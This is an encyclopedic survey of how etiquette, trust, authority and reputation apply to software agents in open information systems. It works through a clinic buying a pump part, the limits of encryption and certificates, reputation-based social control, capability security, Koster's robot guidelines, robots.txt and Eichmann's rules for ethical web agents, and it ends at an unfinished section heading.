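# Etiquette, Trust, Authority and Reputation among Software Agents in Open Information Systems

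## Software agents, the people they act for, and open systems

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for someone and chooses its own steps. People and companies now use such programs to search, compare offers, negotiate, buy and write. These programs deal with agents that strangers built, on networks that nobody controls as a whole. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have borrowed four notions from human society to think about how agents should deal with one another. Etiquette is considerate conduct towards other people's systems and time, which participants maintain mostly without legal or technical enforcement. Trust is one agent's willingness to depend on another for a given task, based on what it expects the other to do. Authority is the recognised power to act for somebody or to give binding instructions. Reputation is what a community reports about an agent's past conduct,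 for those who have not dealt with it themselves. The case for using all four rests on the claim that encryption, passwords and firewalls cannot protect such a network on their own.

### Agents and principals

Computer scientists never settled on one definition of an agent. *Intelligent agents in an e-literate society* (Dowling, 2003) gathers several. Laurel (1990) described an agent as a character, played by the computer, that acts for the user. Kinoshita and Sugawara (1995) defined it as a goal-directed object that solves problems on its own by collaborating, competing or negotiating. For O'Hare (2000), an agent has beliefs about its surroundings and itself, as well as desires and intentions. Its desires are computational states that it wants to maintain, and its intentions are computational states that it is trying to achieve.

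Acting on someone's behalf is not enough to make a program an agent. Charles Petrie objected in 1996 that this test seems to cover all computers and all software, and Carl Hewitt (2009) repeats the remark with approval in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*. A payroll program, for example, acts for an employer, but it follows steps a programmer set in advance, whereas an agent told to buy a spare part may choose which directory to search, which sellers to ask and when to stop looking. The difference is one of degree, and vendors have exploited that from the start. *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents* (1996), part of an early overview of the field, criticized the sale of ordinary disk compressors as "compression agents".

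The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. If a clinic sets a program to buy a spare part, the clinic is the program's principal, and the selling firm is the principal of the agent on the other side of the sale. Dowling points out, however, that estate agents, literary agents and employment agents have to balance the claims of more than one party. A shopping agent that a marketplace gives away might likewise serve both the shopper and the marketplace. Dowling adds that some programs on the internet resemble secret agents more than servants, since they collect information about people who never asked for their services. Drawing on van der Lubbe (2000), Dowling distinguishes two threats to privacy: a user's own agent may escape the user's control and disclose too much, and other people's agents may try to extract information from it.

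### What the 1990s expected, and what came

The 1996 overview predicted mail filters and calendar schedulers in the short term. Within three to five years, agents would do some restricted buying and selling, as proposed for Kasbah, an experimental marketplace for trading agents. Agents that could learn, collaborate and negotiate with real skill were more than seven years away. The overview also raised concerns that still sound current, including how an owner would stop an agent from running up a huge credit card bill, and whether the company that wrote an agent or the customer who adjusted it would be liable if it gave other agents bad advice and somebody lost money.

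Most of the predicted buying and selling by agents did not happen on schedule. Hewitt, looking back, wrote that no agent development system for large internet applications had had any significant commercial success. He blamed researchers for modelling agents on the mind of a single person, and thought that large software should copy organisations instead. He was promoting a rival design of that kind, which is a reason to discount his explanation somewhat. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues agree, in their survey *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025, since extended to 2026), that agents stayed largely in research prototypes and closed systems, but they think the agents were too weak to be worth the trouble. The Semantic Web, a plan to label web content with meanings that machines could process, required site owners to agree on vocabularies and annotate their pages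 at great cost, and no agent was capable enough to make this worthwhile. Dowling's remark of 2003 that agents were among the fastest-growing uses of AI is compatible with both accounts, because she counted assistants such as the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office.

Large language models removed much of that obstacle, because agents built on them can work with web pages and emails that nobody has annotated. A language-model agent is a software agent in which a large language model chooses the steps and can use tools. A fairly simple program sends the model a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far. The model produces more text, part of which the program treats as a command, such as running a search, sending a message or paying an invoice. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the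 task ends.

Companies have meanwhile released protocols for connecting agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to reach outside tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers find and communicate with each other. Petrova and colleagues also list payment protocols for agents from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. By their count, works matching "agentic AI" made up about 273 of every 100,000 computer science publications in 2025 and about 807 in the first five months of 2026, while works on the agent languages of the 1990s peaked at about 44 in 2003. These figures reflect researchers' attention and the popularity of the phrase, not the number of agents in use.

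Two differences from older agents matter for dealings between strangers. The first is that newer agents can send each other requests in free text, whereas designers in the 1990s gave agents formal message languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, which defined the meaning of a request or promise as well as its format. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) illustrates the benefit of a formal language with an example. Someone wants to avoid a visitor and has their agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer if it already has the time on file, but it should not ask the visitor, naming the person who wants to know. A formal language has separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and for asking it to find out. In free text, the receiving model has to infer which request the sender meant, and it may infer wrongly.

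The other difference is that nobody can predict a language-model agent's behavior by reading its code. The code is mostly the cycle described above, and the choices come from a model with billions of numerical settings adjusted in training. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that books sensible flights to a conference once and, the next time, books a return flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. Good past results do not guarantee good future ones, and in a chain of agents, others may act on the bad booking long before a person notices. Dignum and Dignum call the older agents controllable but limited, and suggest keeping a traditional agent in charge while a language model fills in particular parts. They argue from examples, offer no measurements, and come from the older tradition whose tools they recommend. Still, their basic point seems hard to dispute. A buyer in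 1996 could not inspect an unfamiliar seller's code either, but now even the seller cannot fully predict what its own agent will do.

### What makes a system open

An open information system is a network that anyone may join with their own components, with no central body that checks or controls them all. The idea goes back to Hewitt's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) expected that computer applications would come to consist of parts that different people had developed separately, for reasons of competition, cost, geographical distance, and the developers' different goals and responsibilities. The parts would keep changing and would have nothing in common except the ability to communicate. They would share no "global objects", meaning no common store of facts or definitions that every part could consult.

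That forecast was about software in general and came years before the web. Hewitt (1987), in *Offices are Open Systems*, applied it to office work and proposed due process as a central activity in how organisations handle information. His later paper describes the underlying difficulty, which is that information in such systems overlaps and often conflicts, and there is no central arbiter of truth. If a parts catalogue and a manufacturer's notice disagree about whether a valve fits a pump, no component has the authority to decide for everyone which is right.

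*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, distinguishes closed systems, where the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together, from open systems, where agents can come and go at any time, possibly without telling anyone. Nearly all the research it covers, on how agents predict one another's behaviour, assumes closed systems. The results may therefore not apply to agents that have just arrived or could soon leave.

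*Markets and Computation*, an early proposal to run computer systems as markets, stresses that the software in an open system serves different owners with different goals. It contrasts markets with firms, where colleagues share an interest in the outcome and can do without advertising, negotiation and invoices. Dealings across a market require all three, and the parties must also establish adequate trust. A clinic's purchasing agent is in the first situation when it orders from the clinic's own stockroom, and in the second when it deals with outside sellers.

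Openness comes in degrees. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) defines it as the ability of components to join and leave without anyone having to redesign the rest. The paper notes that perfectly open systems are rare, since even a server that sends personalised information has to add each new client to its distribution lists. A public directory may screen sellers slightly by asking for an email address and a fee, but this gives buyers almost no information about the goods.

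Huhns and Buell (2002) argued in *Trusted Autonomy* that a central authority, a common vocabulary, fixed identities and unchanging components would remove many of the web's problems, but also much of what makes the web useful. They therefore take the web's openness as given and look for protection compatible with that openness, such as a network of reputations. Their argument is brief, and it leaves room for partial authorities, such as a marketplace that vets its own sellers.

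### What the usual security mechanisms do

According to *Markets and Computation*, a legal system can only penalise those who break a rule, while a computer system can often make breaking it impossible. Most familiar security mechanisms work this way.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It hides the clinic's card number from anyone who intercepts the order, but not from the seller, who needs the number.

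A password is a secret that a system accepts as evidence of identity. If someone presents it, the system treats them as the account holder, even if they are not. Programs generally use long random strings for the same purpose.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The sender uses a private key to compute a value from the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. If a single character of the text changes, the check fails. The clinic can thus establish that the holder of a certain key signed this offer at this price. To connect the key with a named company, the clinic needs a certificate in which a third party vouches for the connection.

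Access control determines what each account may do inside a system. The clinic might let its purchasing agent read the stock list and create orders but not access patient records.

A firewall checks traffic between a network and the outside against a set of rules. It might block every outside connection to the clinic's records server but let outgoing orders through.

Researchers call these mechanisms hard security. They either admit a party or refuse it. For Huhns and Buell, security establishes who the other party is and which actions it may take, while trust concerns whether it will choose the right ones among those actions.

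### The clinic and the pump part

A clinic needs a replacement part for a pump. The part is worth 500 euros to the clinic, which has told its purchasing agent to spend no more than 400. The agent finds three seller agents in a public directory, none of which it has dealt with before. Each offers the part for 300 euros. The agent cannot judge the part before paying, and a bad part is worth nothing, so the clinic will end up either 200 euros better off or 300 euros worse off. Because all three offers have the same price and fall within the spending limit, the agent cannot use either to choose a seller.

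The example is small enough to calculate with, and it raises four questions.

- How should the agents behave? The clinic's agent could query a seller's catalogue a thousand times a minute, or reserve parts from all three sellers and abandon two of the orders. David Eichmann proposed rules for conduct of this general kind in 1994, when the agents in question were mostly programs gathering web pages.
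- Whom should the clinic's agent believe? All three sellers describe their part as sound, and a dishonest seller would use the same words as an honest one.
- What may it agree to? The clinic has delegated a limited part of its own authority, with a ceiling of 400 euros. A seller might propose the part at 300 together with a yearly service contract, which the clinic's instruction neither allows nor forbids.
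- What do others say of the sellers? Other clinics may have bought from them and left reports. The agent would then have to work out how much those reports are worth, given that a seller could have written some of them itself.

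## What encryption, passwords and firewalls leave unsettled

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent picks one of the three sellers and uses hard security correctly throughout. The seller's agent presents a certificate that links a public key to a named firm. The clinic's agent checks the certificate and sends back a random string. The seller's agent transforms the string with its private key, and the clinic's agent reverses the transformation with the public key. If this yields the original string, the other party holds the private key. The two agents then encrypt everything they send, and the seller signs its offer of a sound part for 300 euros. The clinic pays and a week later receives a part that does not work.

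None of the mechanisms failed. *Securing Multi Agent Societies* (Singh and Sycara, 2004) includes a challenge of this kind in its design for a society of agents, and warns against reading too much into a valid certificate. Each side can be sure whom it is dealing with, where a document came from, and that nobody is listening in, but the other agent may still lie or have no intention of providing the services it advertises. The signed offer has some value afterwards, because the clinic can use it to show a court or other clinics that this seller made this promise.

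The formal message languages of the 1990s had the same gap. In *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*, Poslad and Calisti examined the standards behind one of them, FIPA-ACL. Its definitions ensured that a message matched the sending agent's beliefs and intentions only if agents were truthful. Poslad and Calisti thought a standard could not and should not stop agents from being "economical with the truth". To limit the harm, they proposed encrypting and signing messages and checking that nobody had altered them. These measures would help against impostors, but the clinic's seller was not impersonating anyone.

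### The argument for social control

Rasmusson and Janson (1996), in *Simulated social control for secure Internet commerce*, drew a general conclusion from this sort of problem. They argued, roughly, that hard security controls who gets into a system but gives no protection against those who cheat once inside. In an open system, nobody can verify every participant's code in advance, and no central body can vouch for all of them. Participants therefore also need social control, which means watching one another and avoiding those who behave badly.

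The claim about admission is the easiest to accept. Oey, Warnier and Brazier point out in *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* that the operators of a closed system know all the participants beforehand and usually trust them, so a check at entry can provide most of the security. But a cheat can meet the entry conditions of the clinic's directory as easily as anyone else.

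*Reactive Security and Social Control*, a short follow-up by Rasmusson, Rasmusson and Janson, deals mainly with programs that people download and run. Cryptography, including digital signatures, cannot determine whether such a program is hostile. The program may also do damage even if nobody intended harm, because it has a bug or because somebody uses it in a setting its programmer never considered. The clinic is in a worse position than someone who downloads a program, because the seller's agent runs on the seller's computer, where the clinic cannot inspect it, and even a faultless agent could pass on a false description that its owner typed in.

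Rasmusson and colleagues object that having a central body certify every program on the internet would delay new software and even repairs to old software. They also consider it circular to rely on a trusted third party, since the clinic would then need a reason to trust that party.

Once a thief has bypassed the barrier by getting the clinic's password, they can do whatever the clinic's account allows. Social control is based on the assumption that bad actors are already inside, and is meant to steer business away from them, so one intruder does not defeat it.

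The follow-up distinguishes hard from soft security slightly differently. A hard security mechanism grants a privilege without reviewing it later, whereas a soft one grants privileges as they are needed and takes current risks into account. On this definition, soft security includes software that monitors a running program and compares its actions with what programs of its type normally do. MeatballWiki, a site about online communities, uses the term even more loosely, for gentle ways of discouraging attacks and limiting the damage they cause. All three uses include social control, the part that matters most to a buyer facing an unfamiliar seller.

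### When honesty pays

The argument so far shows a gap in hard security, but not that watching and avoiding people would fill it. To argue that it would, Rasmusson and Janson turn to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

The clinic's purchase can be put in this form. Suppose a sound part costs the seller 200 euros to supply and a useless one costs nothing, and that the clinic and the seller send the money and the part at the same time. Their gains and losses in euros would be:

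| | Seller sends a sound part | Seller sends a useless part |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic pays | clinic +200, seller +100 | clinic −300, seller +300 |
| Clinic does not pay | clinic +500, seller −200 | both 0 |

Whatever the other side does, the seller is better off sending a useless part and the clinic is better off not paying. If they meet only once and care only about these sums, neither gains anything, although an honest exchange would have left the clinic 200 euros and the seller 100 euros better off. In the actual purchase the clinic pays first, so only the seller can cheat, but a clinic that foresees cheating would not buy. Honest sellers then lose sales because of what dishonest ones might do.

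Repeat orders can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose the clinic orders regularly but leaves for good after one bad part. Cheating brings the seller an extra 200 euros once but costs it 100 euros of profit on every later order. Honesty therefore earns more if the seller expects more than two later orders. If the chance of another order is always *p*, the expected number of later orders is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is more than two when *p* is above two thirds. This reasoning fails if both sides know which order will be the last. The seller would cheat on that order, so the clinic would not place it, which makes the order before it the last, and the same problem arises there.

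A clinic may need this part only once in several years, so the threat of losing its business is weak. Social control strengthens that threat by adding the possible loss of other customers. If three other clinics hear what happened and take their next orders elsewhere, the seller has given up 300 euros in profit to gain 200. The seller therefore has more reason to treat each one-time buyer like a regular customer.

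This calculation depends on the seller responding to incentives. It does nothing about a seller whose agent sends the wrong part by mistake, or about an attacker who wants to cause damage and does not care about later sales. Other researchers of the period also thought that security specialists had neglected incentives. Westland (1996), in *A Rational Choice Model of Computer and Network Crime*, complained that people too often discussed computer security in terms of passwords and encryption, as if it were all a matter of locks. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, attributed insecurity at least as much to perverse incentives as to a lack of technical measures.

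### The simulated market

Rasmusson and Janson built a simulated market to test ways of choosing a seller. Prices were fixed, and buyers could not see what the goods were worth before paying. Participants paid a fee every turn and went bankrupt if they ran out of money. Some buyers chose sellers at random, some chose the cheapest, some kept a favourite, and some followed a ranking that they shared with other buyers. Trading took place in rooms, and the shared ranking was tested both in a single room and in nine. The results are qualitative, so they give some indication of the direction in which a rule pushes a market of this design, but not of how much fraud to expect in a real one.

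Applying the same four rules to the clinic's figures gives some idea of why the rules might lead to different outcomes. The numbers below are calculations for the clinic, not results from the simulator.

A buyer who chooses at random gains 200 euros from an honest seller and loses 300 to a cheat, so it breaks even only if 60% of sellers are honest. A fee of 20 euros per turn raises this to 64%. Random choice also gives each cheat as many orders, on average, as each honest seller, at three times the profit per order. If everyone has to pay a fee to stay in the market, cheats can afford to stay longer than honest sellers.

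Choosing the cheapest seller may be worse. An honest seller loses money on any price below 200 euros, while a cheat can charge 150 and keep all of it. A buyer who looks only at price would then always choose the cheat. The rule is harmless if buyers can see quality, but here they can't.

A buyer who keeps a favourite stays with a seller after a good part and switches after a bad one. If there are many sellers, half of them honest, and each always behaves the same way, the buyer will on average get one bad part before finding an honest seller. Two good purchases more than make up for the loss. This is acceptable for a hospital that orders every week, but of little use to a clinic that orders once in several years. Each buyer also has to learn for itself, so a hundred buyers can expect about a hundred bad parts in total.

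With a shared ranking, one buyer's bad experience can protect the other ninety-nine. This is the main attraction of social control, but it has a drawback in a market with fees. Buyers who follow the ranking all go to the top seller, so an honest newcomer gets no orders, pays the fee each turn and eventually goes bankrupt.

Dividing the market into rooms could help or hurt. If reports stay in the room where buyers made them, a cheat can take 300 euros once in each of nine rooms, or 2,700 euros, whereas a single room would expose it after the first sale. But with nine rankings, up to nine different sellers can rank first, and a mistaken report does damage in only one room. Which effect is larger depends on how many sellers cheat and how accurate the reports are. This also assumes that buyers report honestly. Rasmusson and Janson also considered deposits, gossip and paid reviewers.

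The follow-up claims only that a system of mutually suspicious programs would work if its designers managed to build it. The simulation is best read as showing that the idea is coherent and worth testing. The bankruptcies also show that a market can protect buyers while treating some sellers badly.

### Nissenbaum on security and trust

A few years later, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a related argument with a different aim. *Securing Trust Online* (Nissenbaum 2001) argues that access control, identification and surveillance would not produce trust even if they all worked perfectly, and that security, in her terms, both overshoots and undershoots trust. She was responding to many security experts and promoters of online commerce, who believed that better security would lead people to trust one another online.

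Security that guarantees safety leaves no room for trust, because people who trust others accept that those others could harm them, while expecting that they will not. Someone in a room with a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe, but does not trust him. Nissenbaum also argues on empirical grounds that people come to trust one another by taking risks and finding that the other person behaves well, which they cannot do in a perfectly safe setting. She cites research suggesting that surveillance can weaken people's own motivation to behave well.

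Nissenbaum quotes the jurist Richard Posner's reply to this, that trust is only an imperfect substitute for information, so nobody should miss it where full information is available. This seems right for the pump part, since the clinic wants a part that works and would gladly swap trust for certainty. Nissenbaum concedes that trust is not the right approach to a used-car salesman and that a highly secured network suits commerce and banking. She worries that constant checks would stifle creative, political and unconventional activity. The evidence about surveillance concerns human motivation. It may well apply to the people who run the selling firm, but it is unclear why it would apply to a program.

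Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. If trust is only a willingness to depend on another agent for a task, a guarantee increases it. Nissenbaum's contrast requires a richer meaning, in which the trusting party knowingly leaves the other free to do harm.

Nissenbaum's point about undershooting does not depend on this, and it is more important for software agents. Security mechanisms aim to keep outsiders out, but insiders, who have permission to be there, can also do harm. She compares this to murder, citing official US figures in which strangers were only 22% of killers in cases where the relationship was known. The comparison is weak, since people spend most of their time with those they know, and locks may be partly why strangers kill so few. Her online examples are better. Reputable companies, for example, track visitors, collect personal data without permission and send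 unwanted advertising, and firewalls do not stop them because they are not breaking in.

Insiders can cause harm without intending to. Farkas and Huhns (2002), in *Making Agents Secure on the Semantic Web*, imagine a water treatment plant that keeps its maintenance schedule secret to prevent tampering. A student uses the plant's laboratory to test water samples for a school project. She publishes her results, including times and treatments, and others can work out the schedule from them. The plant's access controls did not fail, but they governed only who could read the schedule, not what people could infer from other information.

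### Barriers that limit the damage

Rasmusson and Janson's remark that a bypassed barrier protects nothing applies better to a master password than to access control in general. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* had already set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The paper described several kinds of protection system, including all-or-nothing systems and others that allowed controlled sharing.

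Capability-based security applies this principle extensively. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies a resource and lets its holder use it in certain ways. A program can do only what its tickets allow, and it can give other programs weaker tickets than its own. For example, a program that can read and change a file might give a stranger's program a small intermediary that can only read it. The clinic could give its purchasing agent a ticket for one payment of up to 400 euros, valid for a week, and keep the card number to itself. If someone hijacked the agent, the clinic would lose at most 400 euros.

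Supporters of this approach think security should help programs cooperate safely, rather than simply keep strangers out. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, judge access control partly by how well it distributes the rights that cooperation requires while limiting those that create vulnerabilities. *Robust Composition* (2006), a Johns Hopkins University dissertation, presents a framework for letting separately written programs work together with less risk of damaging one another. It covers potentially malicious programs on potentially malicious machines, a situation close to the one that worried Rasmusson and Janson.

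Capabilities limit the buyer's loss, but they do not make the seller honest. Rasmusson and colleagues object that capability systems only divide privileges more finely, and do not stop a program from leaking information it is allowed to read or from overloading a service. Likewise, the clinic's agent must be able to pay 300 euros to buy the part, and that is all a dishonest seller needs to cheat it. But losing 300 euros is much better than losing control of an account, so the claim about bypassed barriers holds only where privileges are badly divided.

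### Third parties

The clinic could avoid the risk by paying only after testing the part, but that moves the risk to the seller, because the clinic could call a sound part useless and keep both the part and the money. A third party could hold the payment, or a deposit from the seller, but it would then have to decide who was telling the truth. Certification also needs somebody to examine the sellers and sign the certificates.

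Rasmusson and Janson are right that no such body can vouch for everyone, but the clinic only needs somebody who can vouch for one of three sellers, and a marketplace or a trade association might do so. Buyers would still need a reason to trust the third party, but it is easier to find one for a single long-established body than for every new seller.

The same question applies to social control, because somebody has to keep a shared ranking, and a dishonest keeper could sell the top position. Participants can spread the task among themselves. *On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that agents decide whom to believe from credentials, the beliefs of other agents and their own security policies. This makes agents less dependent on a single keeper, but each agent then has to judge many sources.

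### What social control costs the innocent

Singh and Sycara say that a victim's only recourse inside a society of agents is to record the offender's name and refuse to deal with that agent again. They argue that if every member does this, the attacker will have no effect on anyone. That overstates the case, since the first victim has already lost its money. The argument also assumes that victims can tell an attack from an accident.

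Suppose 2% of an honest seller's parts are defective. The chance of at least one defective part in 50 sales is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If buyers abandon a seller after a single bad report, most such sellers will soon go out of business. *Trusted Autonomy* notes that trust often takes several favourable signs to establish and only one unfavourable one to lose. Such caution may be sensible for each buyer, but it hurts sellers when all buyers act on the same report.

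A community can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as a rival's complaint or a dislike of newcomers. Informal avoidance gives the accused no hearing or appeal. A password check is crude, but it applies the same test to everyone.

### Why social control needs cryptography

Buyers can avoid a seller only if they recognise it the next time. Rasmusson and colleagues accept this and propose identities that anyone can create with digital signatures, without asking an authority. The signing key works like a trademark that nobody can forge, and a reputation forms when its owner reuses it. Without signatures, a cheat could trade under an honest seller's name, and a rival could file complaints in the clinic's name.

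Hard security also protects the agents themselves from attacks that a good reputation would not stop. Farkas and Huhns report that an agent connected to a research platform in Italy and killed all the agents it found there. They add that an attacker could kill an agent that sells goods, pose as it and collect the payments. Oey and colleagues describe an attacker who joins a system and fills its directory with false locations, so that messages no longer reach the right agents.

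If anyone can create a key, a cheat can create another. In Singh and Sycara's design, an agent that leaves every field of its identity request blank is guaranteed a new identity, so a boycotted agent might apply again. Tying keys to people or firms makes this harder. Oey and colleagues describe certificate authorities that check a passport, and owners who sign their agents' code so that others can hold the owners responsible. But this brings back the central bodies that Rasmusson and Janson wanted to do without, and it creates records that others can misuse. Rasmusson and Janson's follow-up gives the example of burglars searching for people who have just bought a video recorder and are at work.

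Only the modest claim therefore holds, which the follow-up states when it calls access barriers "necessary but not sufficient". Social control cannot replace hard security, because it depends on signatures to identify participants and on access control to keep them running. But the clinic cannot learn from hard security whether a seller will send a sound part. Courts, warranties and card refunds also deal with sellers who cheat, so social control is not the only way to fill this gap. For a 300-euro part from a seller in another country, though, a lawsuit would probably cost more than the clinic could recover, and other buyers' reports may be the most useful protection it can get.

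## Etiquette on other people's servers

In the purchase so far, the clinic has been the party at risk, but its agent can cause trouble too. Suppose the agent compares parts by requesting pages from a small seller's public catalogue a thousand times a minute. It has not broken into anything, since any customer might make any one of those requests. But the volume of requests slows the site down, other customers give up, and the seller may not get the clinic's order either.

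Etiquette covers this kind of conduct. It consists of norms that participants mostly follow voluntarily. A norm is a shared expectation about what agents must, may or must not do, and breaking one brings some response, such as a complaint to the agent's operator.

The same limit can belong to etiquette, security or law, depending on how it is upheld. A limit of ten requests a minute is etiquette if the seller asks visitors to follow it and relies on them to comply, security if the server refuses the eleventh request in a minute, and law if the limit is in a contract and the seller can sue over a breach.

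Etiquette on other people's servers concerns the strangers who run them, who may never read a word the agent writes. A polite tone therefore matters little, since politely worded requests can still bring down a site. Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation, has written about "human-computer etiquette", which instead concerns how a program treats the person using it, for example whether it interrupts at a bad moment.

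### Koster's guidelines

Martijn Koster, who ran a web server that robots visited regularly, wrote the first widely known rules for them. A robot is a program that follows links across the web and fetches the pages. Koster begins *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) by asking readers whether they really need another robot, since somebody else's may already have collected the data.

Anyone who goes ahead with a robot should include an email address and name the robot in the User-agent field, a line in each web request that identifies the software making it. They should test the robot on their own servers first and stay nearby while it runs, because nobody else can fix it if it misbehaves. Fetching one document a minute is much better than one a second, and one every five minutes is better still. The robot should keep a record of the pages it has visited, request only files it can use, and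 avoid search forms. Koster complains about Fish Search, a program that might send a search for "cars" to a database of people with computer science doctorates.

If somebody objects, the operator should keep the robot away from that site and not lecture the owner about the value of the project. Operators should not work around barriers to show that they can. They should also publish what they collect, so that others do not need to run their own robots.

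Koster's examples of bad conduct show how little it took to annoy people. One robot fetched the same hundred or so documents three times in four days and never published any results. Fish Search once retrieved 25 documents in under a minute. Few servers would be strained by that today, but the robot's operator still gets the benefit while someone else pays for the server, which is the reason for the rule.

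Koster also kept a public list of known robots, and according to *Ethical Web Agents* (Eichmann, 1994), the guidelines and the list together created the first community pressure on robot authors. But even authors who followed the guidelines had no way to find out which parts of a site the owner wanted robots to avoid. In *Important*, a message to a mailing list of web developers, Koster (1994) proposed a standard way for owners to specify this. He called it a "partial solution", and its main attraction was that it required no changes to servers, browsers or protocols. The proposal became robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which robots may fetch which pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal specification in 2022 as RFC 9309.

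### A robots.txt file, line by line

One of the clinic's three sellers might put this file at the top level of its site:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /basket/
Disallow: /search
Crawl-delay: 30

User-agent: TrainingBot
Disallow: /
```

A bot looks for a group of lines with its own name and follows that group. If it finds none, it follows the group with the asterisk.

The first line therefore starts a group of rules for every bot without a group of its own. The second is a request not to fetch any address that begins with /basket/. The third is the same request for the site's search pages, which could otherwise lead a bot through an endless series of results. The fourth is a request to pause for 30 seconds between fetches. Many sites use Crawl-delay, but it is not part of the official standard and some crawlers do not support it.

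In the last two lines, the owner asks a bot named TrainingBot to stay away from the whole site. The rule covers every page because every address begins with a slash. The first four lines do not apply to TrainingBot, since it has its own group. Other bots may read the product pages because the owner has not disallowed those pages.

The file does not block anything. As Eichmann pointed out, the bot itself has to look for the file and follow it. The bot also chooses its own name, so TrainingBot could call itself something else.

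The delay between requests greatly affects the load on the server. Suppose the seller's catalogue has 3,000 pages, and the server takes half a second to build each one and builds them one at a time. A crawler that makes one request a second finishes in 50 minutes and uses half the server's capacity while it runs. With a 30-second delay, it needs 25 hours but uses less than 2% of capacity. Two crawlers at the faster rate, or sixty at the slower one, would leave no room for customers. The clinic's agent, at a thousand requests a minute, would request pages over eight times as fast as the server can build them.

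Slowing a crawler down does not reduce the total server time it uses, which is 25 minutes at either rate. To use less, it has to fetch fewer pages, skip those that have not changed, or use what another crawler has already collected, which is why Koster addressed more than speed.

### The softbot rules and Eichmann's two lists

Koster's robots were only supposed to read. At about the same time, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld were working on softbots, programs that issue commands to a computer system and interpret what comes back. Such a program can change things as well as read them. Eichmann restates the four rules that they proposed, which deliberately echo Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

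- Safety: the softbot should not destructively alter the world.
- Tidiness: it should leave the world as it found it.
- Thrift: it should limit its use of scarce resources.
- Vigilance: it should not allow its client's actions to have unanticipated results.

If the clinic's agent reserves a part from each of three sellers and buys one, it has destroyed nothing, but tidiness requires it to cancel the other two reservations. The rule cannot apply literally to the purchase, since the clinic wants that change. A workable version would be that the agent leaves behind only the changes its task required.

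Eichmann had written a crawler himself, which Koster listed among his better examples. He thought agents were too valuable for people to give up and that nobody could prevent their spread, so he asked what would make them tolerable. His answer depends on whom the agent works for. A service agent, such as a search crawler, gathers information to build a service for many users. A personal agent, which Eichmann called a "user agent" (easily confused with the User-agent field), makes requests for one person or organisation.

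| Rule | Service agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Others can easily trace its activities to its operator | Others can easily trace its activities to its user |
| Moderation | Its pace and frequency suit the capacity of the server and the network | The same |
| Openness | Its information is available to a community whose size matches the scope of its activities | |
| Respect | It keeps to the constraints that server operators set | |
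| Authority | Its services are accurate and up to date | |
| Appropriateness | | It puts the proper questions to the proper servers |
| Vigilance | | It does not allow its user's requests to have unanticipated consequences |

Authority in this list means reliability as a source, and has nothing to do with the power to act for someone.

The lists differ mainly because the two kinds of agent have different justifications for using other people's servers. A crawler visits thousands of sites before anyone has submitted a query. Its operator can defend that only if the results are good and many people can use them, which is why the crawler's list includes authority and openness. The clinic's agent looks for one part for one buyer. Nobody else needs its findings, and the clinic may prefer to keep them private.

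Eichmann asks that a personal agent not crawl the web on its own. Under the rule of appropriateness, the clinic's agent should query a search service for sellers of pump parts, then query those sellers about price and stock. Vigilance addresses the harm a careless request can do, including to the user. Eichmann mentioned agents that flood people with email, and expected that such agents would soon run up substantial charges for their operators.

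Eichmann lists respect for the site owner's constraints only for service agents and does not explain why. He may have thought that a personal agent making a few targeted requests would resemble an ordinary visitor, whom robots.txt did not address. AI companies and website owners now disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to such agents.

### Where the rules conflict

Eichmann saw that a service agent cannot fully follow all five rules. The rules of openness, moderation and respect limit what it does, while the rule of authority calls for more. People will not use a search service with poor information, but a crawler that ignores the limits harms the web it is supposed to serve. He says that operators must balance the rules but does not rank them.

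A crawler that waits 30 seconds between requests takes 25 hours to go through the seller's catalogue once, so a price it reports may be a day old. At one request a second, the price would be less than an hour old, but the crawler would use half the server's capacity.

AI services face the same choice when they keep copies of pages. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that several companies' models use to fetch web pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered some users' questions from pages they had fetched for others, which saves the website work but made the answers out of date. In repeated requests for a number that changed every few seconds or minutes, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Such a delay might not matter to someone reading an encyclopedia article, but it could lead a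 clinic to order a part that the seller had sold that morning.

Obeying robots.txt can also make the material an AI crawler collects less reliable. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a study of news sites with robots.txt files, in which 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A crawler that obeyed every such request would lose a larger share of the reputable sites than of the misinformation sites. This does not necessarily mean that it should ignore the requests, since its operator could pay the reputable sites for access or tell users what is missing.

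Eichmann counts openness as a limit, presumably because an operator who must share the results cannot hoard data. But sharing can also conflict with respect. A seller may be happy for a search engine to list its parts but object strongly if the operator follows Koster's advice to release raw results and publishes a complete copy of the catalogue.

### Whether bots follow robots.txt

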